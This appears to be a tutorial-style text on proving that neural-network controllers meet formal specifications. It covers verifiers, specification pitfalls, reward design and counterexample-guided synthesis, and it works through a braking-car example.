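# Proving that machine-learned controllers meet formal specifications

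## What it means to prove a learned controller correct

A controller is a function that maps the measured state of a physical system to an action. For example, it might set a car's braking force based on speed and distance, or a patient's next dose based on the drug level in their blood. A learned controller gets this function from training on examples or rewards. The function is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights until the controller performs well. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish properties of programs and machines. For a learned controller, the aim is to prove that a property holds for every case in a stated range, whereas a test covers a single case.

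Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. A proof uses a mathematical model of the plant rather than the plant itself. The model often has the form x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), in which the next state depends on the present state x_t and the action u_t. Replacing the action with the output of a controller π gives the closed loop, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), in which the controller and plant act on each other over time. A specification is a precise statement of how the closed loop must behave over a stated set of starting states and disturbances. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) set up control problems this way in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, on the premise that good test results are not enough where safety is at stake.

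Training has the same weakness as testing. A common method penalises the network for instability at sampled states, but *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) points out that this typically guarantees nothing about the other states.

### A car closing on another

Suppose a car follows a lead vehicle that holds a constant speed. The state consists of the gap d, in metres, and the speed v at which the gap is shrinking. The car starts 50 m behind, with v anywhere between 0 and 10 m/s. It can either coast, which leaves v unchanged, or brake, which lowers v by 5 m/s every second until v reaches zero. Braking from v to zero takes v/5 seconds at an average relative speed of v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/10 metres. The specification is that d never falls below zero. Touching at zero relative speed counts as safe, which keeps the inequalities simple.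 The model assumes that the car measures the gap continuously and that the brakes respond at once.

Suppose training produces a controller that brakes when the gap reaches 9.9 m. At 10 m/s the car needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the lead vehicle at 1 m/s. At 9.9 m/s it needs only 9.8 m and is safe. The controller fails exactly when the stopping distance, v²/10, exceeds 9.9 m. This happens at speeds above about 9.95 m/s, which make up 0.5% of the speed range.

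A tester who draws 100 starting speeds at random, uniformly over the range, misses that strip with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 600 tests. If training had produced a threshold of 9.99 m, the strip would be ten times narrower and the tester would need about ten times as many tests. No number of passed tests can rule out a strip narrow enough for all of them to miss.

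Anyone who knows the physics would try 10 m/s first, because higher speed is always worse in this example. A neural network has no such ordering, so its bad inputs can lie anywhere. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested how well random simulation finds them. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and in the prototype they studied, 45 small networks issue the turn commands. They simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks, and ran a hundred batches in each of two settings. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17.07 near-collisions on average. With the aircraft losing vertical separation during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or seven near-collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none.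 Their own method, which works backwards from collision states, usually produced a real failure in under a minute. It also found a kind of failure that the simulations had missed. In the same-altitude simulations, the protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 ft/s when it collided, but the backward search found a case at 882 ft/s.

### Proof by failing to find a violation

No program can check every speed between 0 and 10 one by one, since there are infinitely many. A proof engine, meaning software that decides or proves mathematical statements, gets round this by working on the opposite claim. The engineer writes down what a violation would be and has the engine look for one. For the car that means a speed v with

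0 ≤ v ≤ 10 and v²/10 > 9.9.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy a formula like this one, or proves that none exist. Here it returns "satisfiable" (sat) and a value such as v = 10. This value is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the candidate breaks the specification. If we change the threshold to 10 m, the second condition becomes v²/10 > 10, and the solver returns "unsatisfiable" (unsat) because v² cannot exceed 100 in the allowed range. The unsat result means that no violation exists, which proves that the rule is safe at every allowed speed.

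The annual competition for network verifiers uses the same convention. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that each specification file defines a counterexample, so unsat means the property holds. The organisers often do not know the right answer beforehand. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if running the network on the tool's counterexample confirms it. They put the burden of proof on that tool for a practical reason, which is that anyone can rerun a counterexample, whereas an unsat answer comes with nothing to run and requires trusting the solver.

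Either answer is about the formula, which is only as accurate as the model behind it. The formula above has no separate terms for time or braking, because the stopping distance v²/10 stands in for both. If worn brake pads slow the car at 4.9 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 10.2 m to stop from top speed, and it crashes even though its rule was proved safe.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier declares a statement proved by returning unsat. It is sound if it never returns unsat when a violation exists, and complete if it returns unsat for every true statement in its class.

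Verifiers are often sound but not complete, and the car example shows why. A better controller starts braking at a gap of v²/10 + 0.5 metres, half a metre earlier than it must, and holds the brake until the approach stops. It is safe at every speed. A quick verifier might use only the ranges of the two distances, which are 0.5 to 10.5 m for the gap at which braking starts and 0 to 10 m for the stopping distance. These ranges allow braking to start at 0.5 m when the car needs 10 m to stop. That combination is impossible because the same speed determines both distances, but the ranges don't include this connection. They form an over-approximation, a set that contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. If the over-approximation is safe, so is the car, but otherwise the unsafe behaviour may be one of the impossible ones, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

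Splitting the speed range into forty strips of 0.25 m/s each restores enough precision for the same crude arithmetic to succeed on every strip. In the tightest strip, from 9.75 to 10 m/s, braking starts at 10.006 m or more and the stopping distance is at most 10 m. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes leading network verifiers as working this way, combining fast bounds that are sound but sometimes too loose with repeated splitting that recovers completeness.

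An unsound verifier is much worse than an incomplete one because it can claim to prove something false. The scoring in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, reflects this by giving 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one, so a tool needs fifteen correct answers to offset one error. Unsoundness is also hard to notice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set of problems called SoundnessBench, which the 2025 round included for this reason. Every problem in it contains a violation that standard search methods have trouble finding, so a tool that returns unsat on any of them probably has a bug.

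A complete verification method can still run out of time before it reaches an answer. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, note that deciding whether a closed loop settles to its target is in general NP-hard even when the network has a single neuron, so no known method is fast on all cases. In practice, a verification attempt ends in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

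### Three things one can prove

"The controller is verified" can mean several things, and two of them are compatible with a crash.

The weakest is an open-loop property, which relates the inputs of one evaluation of the network to its outputs and leaves out the plant. For the car, an example is "whenever the gap is 9.9 m or less and still shrinking, the output is to brake". The faulty rule satisfies this property. Much of the work on ACAS Xu has concerned properties of this type. Bak and Tran quote a well-known one, that the system commands a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. They object that it does not show that the turn avoids the collision, or that the system will not change its command a second later. In one of the failures they found, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turn it back in.

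A stronger claim concerns the closed loop over a fixed time. Akinwande and colleagues give a typical definition. The system moves in T steps of length δ from a set of initial states, under any disturbance from a given set. It is safe if every run reaches a goal set at some step and no run is in an unsafe state at any step. This definition includes the plant but doesn't cover what happens after T·δ seconds. With the 9.9 m threshold and a starting speed of 10 m/s, the car begins to brake after 4.01 seconds and hits the lead vehicle after 5.81, and no other starting speed produces an earlier crash. So "no collision within 5 seconds" is true of the faulty rule, and a sound verifier could prove it. Proving safety over a longer time is difficult. Verifiers of this kind push an over-approximation of the possible states forward step by step, and Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) note in *Vancomycert*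 that the errors compound from one step to the next.

We usually want a property that holds for all time, and a short argument proves one for the car. The margin, d − v²/10, is the gap minus the distance needed to stop. While the car coasts, the margin shrinks at rate v. While it brakes, the gap and the stopping distance both shrink at rate v, so the margin stays constant. Therefore, if the controller always brakes by the time the margin reaches zero, the margin never becomes negative, and neither does the gap, however long the trip. A condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, such as "the margin is not negative", is called an invariant.

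The argument also turns a question about all future time back into one about the network alone, namely whether it outputs "brake" at every state with d = v²/10 and v > 0. The 9.9 m rule fails because it still coasts at d = 10, v = 10, while the 10 m rule passes. An open-loop check can therefore establish very little or a great deal about safety, depending on whether someone has proved that the property it checks implies safety for the plant.

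Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, built a general method on this idea and explained it with nearly the same car. They first prove, in a logic for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion, that a family of permitted actions is safe forever. A network verifier then searches for a state inside the invariant where the network picks an action outside the family. If the verifier returns unsat, meaning that no such state exists, the guarantee also holds for the network. Sirman and colleagues use a similar approach for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The verifier checks whether, for every concentration at or below the safe limit, the current level plus the peak increase from the proposed dose also stays at or below the limit. A separate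 computer-checked proof shows that this condition is enough for a treatment of any length, provided that doses are at least as far apart as the time one dose takes to peak.

This kind of proof requires a known invariant. Textbook physics provides one for a braking car, but for many plants none is readily available, so much of the field tries to learn a suitable function, called a certificate, along with the controller.

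### The order of the work

The cruise-control experiment of Teuber and colleagues illustrates most of the stages of such a project. They specified that the cars must not collide, and modelled the plant as a front car at constant speed and a following car that revises its acceleration at least every 0.1 seconds. They then used reinforcement learning to train a network with four layers of 64 neurons. The first proof attempt failed because about 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. Simulations started from those regions ended in crashes. They repaired the network with two rounds of further training, starting about 13% of the runs in regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. The next proof attempt took about two minutes and showed that the network was safe except in a small region at gaps below 0.08, which they leave to a backup emergency brake.

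This loop, in which a learner proposes a candidate and an engine either proves it correct or returns a counterexample, appears in most work on the subject. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for example, a candidate that fails its final check goes back to training. The order of the stages can vary. Sirman and colleagues first work out which property of an unknown function would make the patient safe, then ask how to train a network that has it.

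Two stages remain after a proof succeeds. The first is to check the proof itself, because its parts come from different programs. In the vancomycin study, the larger proof uses the network verifier's result as an axiom, so an error in the verifier would pass unnoticed into the final theorem. The second is to state the claim with its conditions. The cruise controller is safe on a trip of any length if the front car never changes speed, the gap and relative speed stay within the ranges that the proof covers, the backup brake handles the last few centimetres, and the car can brake at 100 m/s². If the model's units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

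## Writing the specification and the model of the plant

A proof engine works on a formula, so someone first has to turn "the car must not hit the vehicle ahead" into one. That means fixing eight things. For the car closing on a lead vehicle, the safety argument rested on these choices:

| What to fix | Choice for the car |
|---|---|
| Starting states | d = 50 m, 0 ≤ v ≤ 10 m/s |
| Unsafe states | d < 0 |
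| Goal | none |
| Time horizon | unlimited |
| Disturbances | none, since the lead vehicle holds its speed |
| Actuator limits | coast, or brake at 5 m/s² |
| Control period | zero, since the controller reacts at once |
| Plant equations | d′ = −v; v′ = 0 when coasting; v′ = −5 when braking, until v = 0 |

Here d′ and v′ are the rates at which d and v change. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a pattern common to many specifications, in which the system guarantees some conditions if certain assumptions hold. In the table, the unsafe states, goal and time horizon define the guarantee, and everything else is an assumption.

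The assumptions need as much care as the guarantee. Suppose the controller reads its sensors every 0.1 seconds instead of continuously, and brakes once it reads a gap of 10 m or less. A car approaching at 9.9 m/s covers 0.99 m between readings. Starting from 50 m, it eventually reads a gap of 10.4 m and coasts, then reads 9.41 m and brakes. It needs 9.80 m to stop, so it hits the lead vehicle at about 2 m/s. The same rule is provably safe with continuous measurement. To be safe with readings every 0.1 seconds, the car must brake at any reading below v²/10 + 0.1v, which is 11 m at top speed.

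Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, puts the controller, disturbance, plant equations and control period into one small program. In slightly simplified notation, the program sys is

(u := π(x); w := any allowed value; t := 0; x′ = f(x, u, w), t′ = 1 while t ≤ T)*

The controller picks an action u, an adversary picks a disturbance w, and the plant follows its differential equation for at most T seconds. The star repeats this any number of times. A safety claim has the form Q(x) → [sys] P(x), meaning that if Q holds at the start, P holds after every run. A run may end at any moment up to T, so the claim also covers the time between sensor readings. Many tools instead use a model that advances in whole steps, and a proof about such a model covers only the instants when steps end. Both kinds of model assume that f is known. Plants that are random or known only from data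 need other methods.

### Four forms of requirement

Each form below must hold for every starting state x₀ in a set X₀ and every disturbance that the model allows.

**Safety.** The state never enters the unsafe set U: x_t ∉ U for all t ≥ 0. For the car, this means d ≥ 0 at all times.

**Stability** means that the state stays near a target and settles there. With the target at zero, the usual definition requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖x₀‖ < δ implies ‖x_t‖ < ε for all t ≥ 0, and that x_t → 0 from every x₀ in X₀. A cruise controller that holds a 20 m gap could satisfy this definition if its state is written as (d − 20, v). If a disturbance such as wind never stops, the state cannot settle exactly at the target, so engineers require it to enter a small region around the target and remain there.

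A **reach-avoid** specification requires the state to reach a goal set G by a deadline N without first entering the unsafe set U. Formally, there is some T ≤ N such that x_T ∈ G and x_t ∉ U for all t ≤ T. For example, within 60 seconds the car must match the lead vehicle's speed at a gap of 5 m or less, without a collision.

**Signal temporal logic.** This language, STL for short, attaches time limits to "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). The formula

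□[0,60] ((d < 15 ∧ v > 5) → ◇[0,2] (v ≤ 2))

requires that whenever, in the first minute, the gap is below 15 m and closing faster than 5 m/s, the closing speed falls to 2 m/s or less within two seconds.

The controller that brakes at 10 m is safe forever under continuous measurement, but it violates this STL requirement. At 10 m/s, it coasts for 0.5 seconds from 15 m to 10 m, then takes 1.6 seconds to slow to 2 m/s, which is 0.1 seconds too late. A proof that a controller meets one requirement therefore may not show whether it meets another.

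### Training aims at an average

Reinforcement learning maximises an expected score. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write this score as J(π) = E[G(τ)], where τ is a run of the controller π from a randomly drawn starting state and G(τ) is the total reward for the run. A specification instead requires a property to hold for every τ.

Suppose training has to pick a single braking distance for the car, with starting speeds spread evenly from 0 to 10 m/s and continuous measurement. Braking at 9.9 m instead of 10 m causes a crash in 0.5% of runs. With a collision penalty of 100, the expected penalty is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 per run. If braking later adds 1 to the reward, the unsafe controller scores 0.5 higher on average than the safe one. The unsafe controller is then the optimal choice, and better training will find it more reliably. A penalty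 above 200 would make the safe controller score higher. But braking at 9.99 m causes a tenth as many crashes, so if it added the same reward, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 to rule it out.

Published rewards have been much further off than this. Knox and colleagues examined nine from research on autonomous driving, and seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. They also calculated the crash rate at which each reward scores driving and staying parked equally. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. The survey is from 2021, and one of the rewards was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. But the test takes little work and applies to any reward.

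In an idealised setting, a large enough penalty does work. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume a plant without randomness in which a crash follows within H steps once it has become unavoidable. Rewards lie between r_min and r_max, each step discounts the future by a factor γ, and a crash costs C on every step from then on. If

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

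the optimal policy never takes an action that makes a crash unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 20, C only has to exceed about 0.22 per step, or about 22 in total.

This is consistent with the penalty of 200 above because the lemma concerns a policy that is optimal in every state separately. Such a policy can brake early at 9.97 m/s and late at 9 m/s, so it never has to trade off one speed against another. A network does face that trade-off, because it uses the same weights for every state and its training stops before it reaches the optimum. In experiments with simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues report far fewer safety violations than with several other methods, but do not claim to have eliminated them.

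### States that are already lost

At a gap of 8 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car hasn't hit anything, but it needs 10 m to stop. Even under full braking, it makes contact 1.1 seconds later at about 4.5 m/s. This state belongs to the losing set, the states from which no action can prevent a later violation. For the car, these are the states with d < v²/10. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that the plant equations and the unsafe states determine this set uniquely. Training the controller therefore can't shrink it, though weaker brakes would enlarge it by changing the plant equations.

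A monitor that checks only the next step can let the car enter the losing set. Suppose it predicts the gap 0.1 seconds ahead and allows coasting whenever the predicted gap is not negative. At 10.5 m and 10 m/s, the predicted gap is 9.5 m, so the monitor allows coasting and the car enters the losing set. The monitor keeps allowing the car to coast until less than 1 m remains, and braking from there leads to an impact at about 9.5 m/s or more. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a three-state example of the same failure and shows that the check becomes sound if the next state must lie in a recoverable set, from which a backup controller can keep the plant safe. For the car, the monitor should require the predicted gap to be at least v²/10. Looking further ahead also works if the prediction covers the time needed to stop, which is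 at most two seconds here.

Mitsch distinguishes the static condition, "never collide", from the predictive condition that a controller must meet now to avoid colliding later. He prefers to state only the static condition in the specification and derive the predictive one by proof. He objects that STL requires people to phrase predictive conditions carefully by hand. The objection seems fair, since the static condition d ≥ 0 is hard to get wrong, while the v²/10 in the predictive condition has to be revised when the control period changes.

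### From metres to network inputs

A predictive condition is stated in units such as metres and seconds, while a network usually receives rescaled numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) illustrate this mismatch in *Vehicle* with a car that must stay on a straight road 6 m wide, so its position p must be between −3 and 3. In each time step a crosswind changes by at most 1, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading s and the previous reading r, and outputs a change c(s, r) in sideways velocity.

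The plant equations reduce to a short formula for the next position, 2p − q + c(s, r) + (change in wind), where q is the previous position. Replacing 2p − q with 2s − r introduces an error of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the wind adds at most 1. The next position therefore stays within 3 m of the centre if

|c(s, r) + 2s − r| < 1.25 whenever |s| ≤ 3.25 and |r| ≤ 3.25.

Daggitt and colleagues use this condition, which turns a claim about an endless drive into a claim about a single evaluation of the network.

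The network receives numbers between 0 and 1, because a conversion step maps the range from −4 m to 4 m onto that interval. For example, 3.25 m becomes 0.90625 and −3.25 m becomes 0.09375. If x₀ and x₁ are the network's two inputs and y is its output, the specification is violated when y + 16x₀ − 8x₁ is at least 5.25 or at most 2.75. A road engineer can check the version in metres, but would be unlikely to notice a wrong digit in this one.

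Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difficulty of connecting the two versions the embedding gap. Let e convert physical quantities into network inputs, let u convert outputs back, and let s(·) now stand for the rest of the system. They split the proof into three statements:

- Ξ(f): the network f has a property Ξ, stated in rescaled numbers.
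- Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e) for every network g: with the conversions around it, any such network has the property Φ, stated in physical units.
- Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)) for every function h: any controller with property Φ gives the whole system the required property Ψ.

Network verifiers can prove Ξ(f). Proof assistants, in which a person writes a proof that the computer checks, are well suited to showing that Φ implies Ψ. Neither handles the step from Ξ to Φ well. Verifiers cannot analyze arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant someone would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly over tens of thousands of inputs. According to Daggitt and colleagues, people usually write the specification three times, for training, for the verifier and for the proof assistant, and judge informally that the versions agree.

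The conversion can also introduce inputs that do not exist. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no switch encoded as 0.0 or 1.0. Verifiers slow down when they must consider separate cases, so people commonly allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample with the switch at 0.97.

Vehicle is a specification language built to close this gap. The user writes the property once, in metres, together with the conversion. A compiler then produces a penalty for training, queries for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for a proof assistant. It also translates any counterexample back into metres. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) extends Vehicle to four proof assistants and proves the crosswind car safe in each.

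Vehicle can check only the properties that its underlying verifier supports. In the 2024 version, Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so Vehicle would reject the braking car's condition d ≥ v²/10 with an error message. Training on the generated penalty doesn't guarantee the property, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

### How specifications go wrong

A sound verifier can correctly return "unsat" for a vacuous specification. Suppose an engineer wants the car to brake during fast approaches and writes the premise v ≥ 36, meaning 36 km/h. The model measures v in m/s and limits it to 10, so no state satisfies the premise. The solver therefore returns "unsat" for every network, including one that never brakes. Engineers can catch this error by running the solver on the premises alone before proving anything. It should return "sat" with an example state, which a person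 can inspect.

A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. The car can meet its safety requirement by braking at 50 m and never approaching, so engineers often add a goal. The reach-avoid requirement above, however, is impossible to meet, because the starting speeds include v = 0 and a car that can only coast or brake stays at 50 m forever if it starts at rest. A starting set that overlaps the losing set also makes a requirement impossible to meet.

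*Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghosh, 2019) presents methods that diagnose infeasible specifications and repair them by relaxing constraints. In one test case, a quadrotor could not reach its goal without crossing a boundary. The repaired specification let it cross, and a person has to decide whether crossing is acceptable.

Leaving out a disturbance is harder to notice, because the proof still succeeds. If the lead vehicle starts to brake at 2 m/s² just as the following car does, the closing speed falls by only 3 m/s per second. The following car then needs a gap of 16.7 m instead of 10 m to bring a closing speed of 10 m/s to zero, so the 10 m rule fails. The crosswind car has no safety margin, so a sensor error of 0.3 instead of 0.25 raises the bound on its next position from 3 to 3.15 m, which is off the road.

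Other specifications, such as the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead, constrain only the network's outputs and do not involve the plant.

Some requirements have no formula at all. Farrell and colleagues give "avoid collisions with pedestrians" as an example of a property that is difficult even to define. A camera supplies pixels, and nobody has a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a pedestrian is present. A common substitute is robustness, which requires that images within a distance ε of a known image x̂ produce nearly the same output:

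‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

A network that fails to detect the pedestrian in x̂ and in every similar image still satisfies this specification. One can instead assume a bound on the perception error, such as the 0.25 in the crosswind example, and prove the controller safe under that assumption. The bound then needs separate evidence, which is usually statistical.

An engineer can also test a formal specification by evaluating the formula on runs that it should accept and runs that it should reject. For example, "no collision within 5 seconds" accepts the run in which the 9.9 m rule leads to a crash after 5.81 seconds, so the engineer learns before attempting a proof that the horizon is too short. Knox and colleagues test rewards in a similar way, by taking two runs that people would clearly rank and checking that the reward ranks them the same way.

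Engineers can get bad runs from real equipment by injecting faults. In a project that Farrell and colleagues summarise, engineers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, and built software monitors to check them during operation. The monitors could detect the injected faults. The experiments also revealed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the physical hardware could do.

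## Learning from an oracle's counterexamples

Given a specification and a plant model, a proof engine can check any controller. It can also help find one, through the same loop of candidates and counterexamples that repaired the cruise controller. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), each counterexample is added to a list of examples, and the learner's next candidate has to fit them all. Whatever answers the learner, usually a proof engine, is called the oracle. Neider (2022), in *Intelligent Formal Methods*, traces the idea to the 1970s, when Biermann and Feldman proposed a similar method for learning automata (machines with finitely many states). The name CEGIS comes from Armando Solar-Lezama's work on program sketching, in which a programmer writes a program with gaps and the loop fills them in.

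### Synthesising a braking rule

The car from the earlier sections closes on the vehicle ahead at a speed v between 0 and 10 m/s and needs v²/10 metres to stop. Suppose its controller brakes once the gap shrinks to c metres, where c is a whole number from 1 to 20, and the car measures the gap continuously. The learner must find a c such that v²/10 ≤ c for every allowed v. It always proposes the smallest c that is safe at every speed on its list of counterexamples, because a smaller c lets the car get closer before it brakes.

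| Candidate | Counterexample | Distance needed to stop | Next candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 4 m/s | 1.6 m | c = 2 |
| c = 2 | 6 m/s | 3.6 m | c = 4 |
| c = 4 | 10 m/s | 10 m | c = 10 |
| c = 10 | none (unsat) | | |

The last answer is a proof that covers every speed from 0 to 10, although the learner only ever used three of them.

The loop splits a hard question into easier ones. "Is there a c that works for every v?" combines "there is" with "every", which makes it much harder for a solver. The learner only has to find a c that works for a short list of speeds, and the oracle only has to find a v that breaks a given c. *Sciduction* (Seshia, 2012) requires the deductive engine to solve an easier problem than the original one. In its example, industry routinely checks whether two circuits are equivalent, but synthesising a circuit from a finite set of components is possible only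 in very limited settings.

The number of rounds depends on which counterexamples the oracle returns. If it returns 10 m/s first, c jumps from 1 to 10 after a single counterexample. If speeds come in steps of 0.1 m/s and the oracle always returns the lowest one that fails, it returns 3.2, 4.5, 5.5 and so on up to 9.5 m/s. Each of these raises c by only 1, so the loop needs nine counterexamples. The loop takes the fewest rounds when the oracle returns the worst violation, which is the speed that makes v²/10 − c largest. Finding that speed is an optimisation problem, which usually takes longer than finding any one violation. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) therefore counts the learner's work per round, the oracle's work per round and the number of rounds separately.

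### The parts of a synthesis problem

Jha and Seshia treat CEGIS as one member of a family they call oracle-guided inductive synthesis (OGIS). A problem in this family has four parts:

- **Examples.** The domain E contains every example that could come up. For the car, these are the starting speeds from 0 to 10 m/s.
- **Concept class.** This is the set 𝒞 of candidates, each of which is a subset of E. The rule "brake at c metres" corresponds to the set of speeds at which it is safe, S_c = {v ∈ E : v²/10 ≤ c}. S₁ contains the speeds up to about 3.16 m/s. The rules from c = 10 to c = 20 all correspond to the same concept, E itself, because the theory ignores differences between programs that behave alike.
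- **Specification.** This is the set Φ ⊆ 𝒞 of correct concepts. For the car, Φ contains only E.
- **Oracle interface.** This lists the types of query the oracle accepts and the type of reply it gives to each.

The task is to find a concept in Φ when the learner can access E and Φ only through the interface. Formally, a learner is a mapping from the history of queries and replies to a new candidate and a new query. An oracle is a mapping from that history and the latest query to a reply. Neider points out that the oracle can check candidates but usually has no correct answer to compare them with. In the car example, the solver used the condition v²/10 > c and did not need the correct answer, 10.

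The most common query types are these:

| Query | The learner sends | The oracle returns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | an example | whether it is positive, meaning that some correct concept contains it |
| Witness | a request for a positive or a negative example | such an example, if there is one |
| Counterexample | a candidate | an example that refutes it, or nothing if the oracle finds none |
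| Correctness | a candidate | "yes" if it is correct, otherwise a counterexample |
| Crafted correctness | a candidate and a specification that the learner has made up | the same as for correctness, but for that specification |
| Distinguishing input | a candidate and the examples it fits | another candidate that fits them and an example on which the two differ, or "no" |

Different combinations of queries give different methods. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* learns finite automata from membership and correctness queries. CEGIS, including sketching, uses positive witnesses and counterexamples.

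Synthesis from distinguishing inputs is meant for cases where the full specification is missing or hard to check, such as working out what obfuscated malware does. Suppose the learner has only seen that the car must be safe at 4 m/s. The rules c = 3 and c = 4 both fit, but 6 m/s distinguishes them because the car needs 3.6 m at that speed. The learner makes a membership query to find out whether the rule has to handle 6 m/s, and a person can answer it. The learner makes a correctness query only when one candidate is left. A trained network can also answer queries about its own behaviour, which is one way to extract a simpler program from it.

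Some counterexamples show that a candidate is wrong without showing how to correct it. Suppose the learner is looking for an invariant that rules out collisions for the braking car, and proposes the set of states in which the gap is at least 4 m. The oracle finds a car 5 m away and closing at 10 m/s. After 0.2 seconds of braking, this car is 3.1 m away and closing at 9 m/s, so it has left the set. The learner could add the later state or remove the earlier one. In ICE learning, a framework that Neider extends, the learner receives the pair as a constraint that any future candidate containing the earlier state must also contain the later one. In this case the learner should remove the earlier state, because a car closing at 9 m/s needs 8.1 m to stop.

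### What differs from ordinary machine learning

Jha and Seshia list several differences between formal synthesis and ordinary machine learning. Synthesis usually searches through general programs or automata and relies on general-purpose solvers. Machine learning uses specialised classes, such as linear functions or networks of a fixed form, with algorithms designed for each class. Synthesis also has to meet a formal specification exactly, while machine learning accepts noisy data and some errors.

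The most important difference between synthesis and machine learning is that in synthesis the engineer designs the oracle, choosing which queries it answers and which counterexamples it returns. In machine learning, examples usually come from a fixed collection or a probability distribution, and where the theory does include an oracle, the problem specifies it in advance. For the car, a better oracle reduced the number of counterexamples from nine to one without any change to the learner.

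Learned controllers combine the two traditions. The candidates are networks, and the learner is usually gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty. But the result has to meet a specification, and an oracle supplies some of the examples. *Machine learning and logic* (Ganesh, Seshia and Jha, 2023) groups CEGIS with other "corrective feedback loops", including reinforcement learning. The correction in reinforcement learning is a numerical reward, whereas a counterexample is a specific case that the learner can store and use to test every later candidate.

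### Why the class of candidates has to be restricted

Because the rule uses one c for all speeds, a single counterexample can correct it at lower speeds too. If the car could instead use a separate braking distance for every speed, a learner could respond to the counterexample at 10 m/s by raising the distance for exactly 10 m/s and leaving it unchanged for 9.99 m/s. There are infinitely many speeds, so the learner could go on like this forever.

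Seshia calls a restriction like this a structure hypothesis. His approach, which he named sciduction, combines the hypothesis with induction, which generalises from examples, and deduction, which answers the learner's queries. For a machine that switches between modes, the hypothesis might be that each switching condition is a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. Seshia argues that the restriction should be strict, because an unrestricted learner can fit the examples it has seen but has no basis for generalising to others.

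A restriction can exclude good controllers as well as bad ones. If c could only go up to 8, the learner would have no candidates left after the counterexample at 10 m/s. That would prove that no rule in the class works, but a rule outside it might. Using the same c at every speed also makes the car overcautious. At 1 m/s it brakes 10 m away and stops with 9.9 m to spare, whereas the rule "brake at v²/10" would let it close the whole gap.

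### When the oracle finds nothing

If the oracle finds a violation, it answers both a counterexample query and a correctness query with a counterexample. If it finds none, only its answer to a correctness query proves that the controller meets the specification.

For example, an oracle that only tests 100 random speeds will usually pass the faulty 9.9 m rule, and a loop that then stops returns a rule that can cause a crash. Jha and Seshia deliberately define CEGIS with the weaker query because many practical oracles cannot declare a candidate correct, sometimes because the verification problem is undecidable. A controller synthesised with CEGIS is therefore guaranteed to meet its specification only if the oracle that accepted it was a sound verifier.

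Verifiers can also fail in ways that this theory leaves out. If a verifier times out or returns "unknown", the learner gets no example. If it works with over-approximations, it may report a violation that cannot happen. Neider excludes such replies by assuming that the teacher, his name for the oracle, is honest, which means that its counterexamples never rule out a correct candidate. An impossible violation might rule one out, and the loop could then miss a solution that exists. The error would not lead to a false proof as long as the verifier that accepts the final candidate is sound.

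### Whether the loop ends

Neider assumes that the learner is consistent, meaning that it proposes a candidate that fits all the examples so far whenever one exists. He also assumes that the oracle's reply to a wrong candidate always rules out that candidate. No wrong candidate can then come up twice, so the loop must end if the class is finite. For the car, nine of the twenty candidates are wrong, so the oracle can return at most nine counterexamples.

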